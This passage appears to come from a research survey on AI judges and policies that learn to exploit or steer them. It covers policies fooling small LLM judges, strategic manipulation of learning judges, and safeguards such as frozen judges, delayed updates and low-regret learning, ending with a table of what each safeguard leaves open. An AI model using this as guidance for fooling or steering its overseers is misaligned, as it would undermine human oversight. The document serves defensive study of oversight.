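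| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | True accuracy, before and after | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% | 47% |

Training on the true answers didn't detectably help this policy either, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve, but the weaker judges probably caused its decline. Even the largest judge missed simple errors. It accepted a solution by the larger policy whose only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

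Within one model family, larger judges are harder to fool, but size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters came from three families, and trained policies fooled some of them far more than others. A larger judge also takes more compute for every verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the extra capacity can still be worthwhile when the judge is already bigger than the policy, at least for judges that answer without reasoning first.

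The alternative is to let the judge adapt as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper's remedy is to feed the policy's internal activations to the reward model so that it can adapt. This makes fixed flaws harder to exploit, but it also lets the policy influence its judge again.

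### Letting the judge commit first

A developer can train the judge thoroughly and only then let the policy adapt to it. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The judge first learns from outcomes that a program can verify, then stays fixed while the agent trains. In game-theoretic terms, the judge is the leader and the agent is the follower.

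Leading can require a judge to do things that look wasteful. Suppose a debater gains 1 point from a fake citation that the judge doesn't check and loses 3 points from one that it does. Faking then loses points on average once the judge checks more than a quarter of citations, so a judge that commits to checking 30% will soon see almost no fakes. But if the judge keeps learning from recent debates, and each check takes a little effort, it will learn that checking is wasteful and check less, and the fakes will return. The reviewers in *PROVE* gave up a rule in much the same way.

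Who leads also depends on how often each side updates. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version. If it retrains every few hours and the spammers adapt once a week, they do best to write emails that will get past the filter after it retrains. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the two sides end up at the equilibrium in which the slower one leads. It also cites ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares, then came back to earn them.

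Frequent retraining can therefore make the policy the leader, but that isn't always bad. Zrnic and colleagues show that in one standard prediction problem, both the decision-maker and the people it classifies prefer the equilibrium in which those people lead. A judge may do worse by leading with a poor standard than by following.

### Cutting the credit for steering

Scoring each episode separately removes the credit for steering. For a month-long task, a developer could approximate this by scoring each week's work with a judge chosen before that week began, and never regrading it. But the agent then gets no credit for early work whose value only appears later, and such work is often the reason for setting a long task. When choosing among finished models, the developer also has to score them all with the same judge, one that none of them trained with. Otherwise the choice could reward steering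 again.

Delay is a more flexible tool. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a leader that learns from the responses of an agent, which may respond badly on purpose to mislead it. Suppose the leader learns about each response only after D rounds. The agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it gives each round γ times the weight of the one before. Misleading the leader can then gain it at most

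γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

It will never give up more than this in any round. To keep the sacrifice below 0.01, the leader needs these delays:

| Weight on the next round, γ | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11,508 rounds |

Reassigning agents between judges has a similar effect to making them less patient. If an agent has a 10% chance of moving to another judge after each round, and maximizes only its own rewards, it has the same incentives as an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Reassignment doesn't protect the judge if the agent's replacement is a copy with the same long-term goal, because the first agent still has a reason to influence what the judge does after it leaves.

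Delay slows learning. A simple method runs D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's total loss by D, though Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to a fixed added loss in several settings. When the learner is a judge, delay also gives the policy another D rounds to exploit a flaw it has already found.

### Learning rules that resist steering

A judge with low swap regret limits a shaper's long-run gain to roughly its Stackelberg value. But learning can be slow, and the guarantee doesn't extend to panels whose members randomise separately. Collina and colleagues have in mind competing sellers who may not trust one another enough to share random numbers and may face rules against sharing information. A developer who runs all the judges can share random numbers among them, so the panel can act as a single learner. That learner must choose among combinations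 of actions, and there are 1,000 combinations for three judges with ten actions each.

Protection is much easier in games with a known structure. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose a buyer enters a long series of these auctions. Each item's value to the buyer is a new random draw, and the seller can change the reserve price in each auction, which is the lowest bid it accepts. The buyer wants low regret compared with the best fixed rule for turning values into bids. It also wants robustness, meaning that the seller's average revenue stays close to what the best single auction would earn.

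Early bidding rules achieved both by controlling a form of swap regret. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts these rules' total regret over T auctions on the order of T⁷ᐟ⁸. Ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 points in a million auctions, compared with 1,000 for rules whose regret grows as √T.

Cai and colleagues show that a much simpler condition is enough, namely that the buyer has low linearized regret against the single alternative of always bidding 0. Linearized regret uses the slope of the buyer's payoff at its current strategy to estimate what the alternative would have earned.

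A small case shows why this works. Let the buyer's values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let it bid either 0 or b. It bids b for the top share q of its values. If the reserve price is b, its expected payoff is q − q²/2 − bq, which has a slope of 1 − q − b. The seller's revenue is bq, which can be rewritten as

bq = q(1 − q) − q(1 − q − b)

The first term, q(1 − q), is what the seller would earn by posting a price of 1 − q. It never exceeds ¼, the revenue of the best single auction. The rest equals the linearized regret from not bidding 0, so the seller can earn more than ¼ only by adding to the buyer's linearized regret.

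Suppose b is 0.6 and the buyer bids whenever the item is worth more than 0.5 to it. The seller earns 0.30, which is 0.05 above the cap. The buyer still makes an average profit of 0.075, so it has no regret about bidding by the ordinary measure. But it loses nearly 0.1 on the least valuable items it buys, and its linearized regret is 0.05, equal to the seller's excess. Cai and colleagues give a longer example in which a buyer has negative ordinary regret while the seller's excess keeps growing in proportion to T.

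Any standard algorithm for online linear optimisation can keep linearized regret low. With multiplicative weights, the buyer's regret and the seller's excess revenue both grow as √(T log K), where T is the number of auctions and K is the number of positive bids. The previous best bound was √(TK). For a million auctions and 1,000 bids, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 2,600 and the previous one about 32,000. Another version limits the seller's total excess revenue to a constant, however many auctions there are. Cai and colleagues also extend the approach to buyers who don't know how their own values are distributed.

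*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for several bidders who all use the method. The result holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. Multiplicative weights is robust here because it learns from the slopes, whereas it is easy to exploit when it learns from the payoffs of individual bids.

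These guarantees don't transfer directly to neural judges, and Zhao explicitly leaves general games aside. The proofs require the buyer's payoff to be concave in the numbers it adjusts, so that following the slope leads to the best strategy. That isn't guaranteed when those numbers are a neural network's weights. The argument also depends on the seller's revenue being the buyer's payment, whereas a debater's reward doesn't come out of the judge's payoff. Finally, Cai and colleagues assume that the buyer sees the reserve price after each auction and so knows what every other bid would have earned, but a judge may never find out which debater was right.

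The buyer in the example did well on average but badly on its marginal purchases. A judge could likewise be accurate on average while a debater benefits from its mistakes in borderline cases, so a developer may still want to track the accuracy of the judge's least confident verdicts separately.

### A judge that expects manipulation

A more sophisticated judge could account for the other side's motives when interpreting its messages. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) models an algorithm with access to the true state of a case, a number between 0 and 1, that sends a recommendation to a judge, who makes the decision.

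A naive judge applies a fixed rule to every recommendation it receives. In one example, a loan officer underweights high probabilities, treating an 80% chance of repayment as 67%. An algorithm that corrects for this reports 94%, so the officer acts as if the chance were 80%. The algorithm can control such a judge completely if, in every case, some recommendation leads to the algorithm's target decision.

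An algorithm that advises a judge may not need to experiment to learn the judge's rule. Xu and Dean show that it can infer the rule from past decisions, even if its advice was always honest. This is easier when some cases looked the same to the judge but came with different recommendations. A record of honest advice is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm couldn't steer the judge later.

Now suppose the judge catches on, and the two sides take turns adapting. The judge wants to double the odds in every case, so that it treats a true 50% as 67%, while the algorithm wants decisions to match the truth. The algorithm halves the odds it reports. The judge works this out and quadruples the odds it hears, so the algorithm divides them by four, and so on:

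| Algorithm's revisions so far | Report when the truth is 50% | Report when the truth is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

In principle, the judge can still decode each report. But the reports are so close together near zero that a little rounding would make the two cases look identical.

If both sides instead settle into an equilibrium, the judge learns only which of a few intervals contains the true value. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the algorithm's preferred decision equals that value, and the judge's preferred decision is always 0.1 higher. The most informative equilibrium then has two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", which the judge answers with decisions of 0.45 and 0.95. When the true value is 0.7, both decisions are 0.25 away from the one the algorithm prefers, so it gains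 nothing by misreporting which side of 0.7 a case falls on.

In this example, the judge does worse by being suspicious than by being manipulated. When it is suspicious, its average squared error, by its own standard, is about 0.031. Had it stayed naive and let the algorithm control it, every decision would have been 0.1 too low, for a squared error of only 0.01. If the two sides disagree by 0.3, no information gets through in equilibrium, and the judge's error is 0.083, slightly better than the 0.09 it would have under full control. So suspicion helps the judge only when the adviser's aims are far from its own.

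Debate may avoid some of this loss, because an opponent can expose a false claim and the judge can check it, while nobody can check a recommendation in this model. Xu and Dean leave open how a judge would detect manipulation.

### The designer as shaper

A designer can also use shaping deliberately, by training a protocol's rules against participants that learn. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) train an agent they call a mechanism, which is the simple shaper that Khan and colleagues compared with SHAPER. The mechanism stays fixed during each trial and learns from its total return. In 12 two-player games, it matched the best of the alternatives, which included tit-for-tat and a LOLA agent, but it clearly beat them only in the prisoner's dilemma.

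Their other test is closer to designing a protocol. Four participants each put some of their money into a pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6. The mechanism then divides the pool among them, and its reward is their average income. If it splits the pool equally, each unit a participant contributes returns only 0.4 to that participant, who therefore earns the most by contributing nothing. If it divides the pool in proportion to contributions, each unit returns 1.6 and everyone should eventually contribute everything, which is the best possible outcome.

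The trained mechanism nevertheless outperformed proportional sharing. It can't have led to a better final outcome, so its advantage must have come from getting participants to contribute sooner. In the only ten learning steps that the simulated participants took, proportional sharing would lead a participant with an endowment of 1 to raise its contribution by 60 percentage points, but one with an endowment of 0.2 to raise it by only 12.

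The mechanism also did best with people, in an experiment where 236 groups of four played for real money. This evidence is weaker because many players dropped out and a program made random moves in their place. Balaguer and colleagues excluded those moves, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them.

Duque and colleagues instead give the shaping rule to the participants. They apply Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. A company's spending lowers the risk of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought for everyone, but only that company pays for it.

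With the original settings, Duque and colleagues found almost no conflict between private and collective interests. Even investors who cared about little besides environmental scores didn't change the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied by 70 the parameter that controls how strongly mitigation reduces climate risk. The results come from this altered economy, so they are weak evidence about real climate policy.

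In the altered version, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with added environmental incentives. The Advantage Alignment agents spent the least on mitigation but reached the same final climate risk, because they spent mostly when the risk was rising and shared the cost. Rewarding PPO agents for everyone's combined profit, which seems a more direct way to get cooperation, failed over ten random seeds once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment kept finding the same solution with up to ten agents.

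These agents had little chance to defect. All the companies shared one network and all the investors another, so no company could switch to pursuing only its own profit while the others kept cooperating. The researchers stopped training after 70 million steps because performance fell beyond that point, so the cooperative outcome might not have lasted.

### Who checks the designer, and what if participants shape back?

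The training method in *The Good Shepherd* works with any objective. In the pool game the mechanism maximised the participants' income, but in the prisoner's dilemma it maximised its own. A judge meant to shape debaters towards honesty would shape them towards whatever its training signal rewarded, including anything it rewarded by mistake. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which people formally make the decisions and are held responsible for them while an algorithm's designer gets the outcomes it wants.

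An outside reviewer can't tell from the participants' good behaviour whether the designer's aims are sound, because a shaping mechanism produces the behaviour its designer rewards. The reviewer would need to know the mechanism's objective, and could then train new participants against the mechanism and measure the results with labels the designer doesn't control.

The participants in *The Good Shepherd* couldn't shape the mechanism in return, since they learned naively and it stayed fixed while they learned. If a designer keeps updating the mechanism on the same participants' behaviour, the participants could hold back contributions until the terms improve. Learners can also affect a shaper without planning to. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models to exploit learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers reduced their own cooperation more slowly against learners that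 started out less cooperative.

A developer could combine several safeguards by updating the judge rarely and training it on old transcripts with independent labels. Because such a judge changes slowly, the agent mostly has to adapt to it, and an agent that puts little weight on future rewards will have difficulty influencing it. The judge is also slow to correct its own flaws, so it would need to be strong from the start.

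| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | All steering of the judge's learning | Flaws present from the start |
| Judge that commits first | Gains from moving a judge that follows recent data | A badly chosen standard, and pressure to drop checks that seem useless |
| Single-episode scoring | Credit for giving up reward now to move the judge | Selection between models, and goals that extend beyond the episode |
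| Delayed updates and reassignment | Large sacrifices by impatient agents | Patient agents, copies with shared goals, and flaws that persist during the delay |
| Learning with low swap regret | Long-run gains above the Stackelberg value | Steering up to that value, slow learning, and panels that randomise separately |
| Slope-based learning in auctions | Lasting revenue above the best single auction | General games and neural judges |
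| Judge that expects manipulation | Full control by an adviser | Lost information, and how to detect manipulation |
| Designer that shapes participants | Some selfish outcomes that ordinary learning reaches | The designer's own aims, and participants that shape back |
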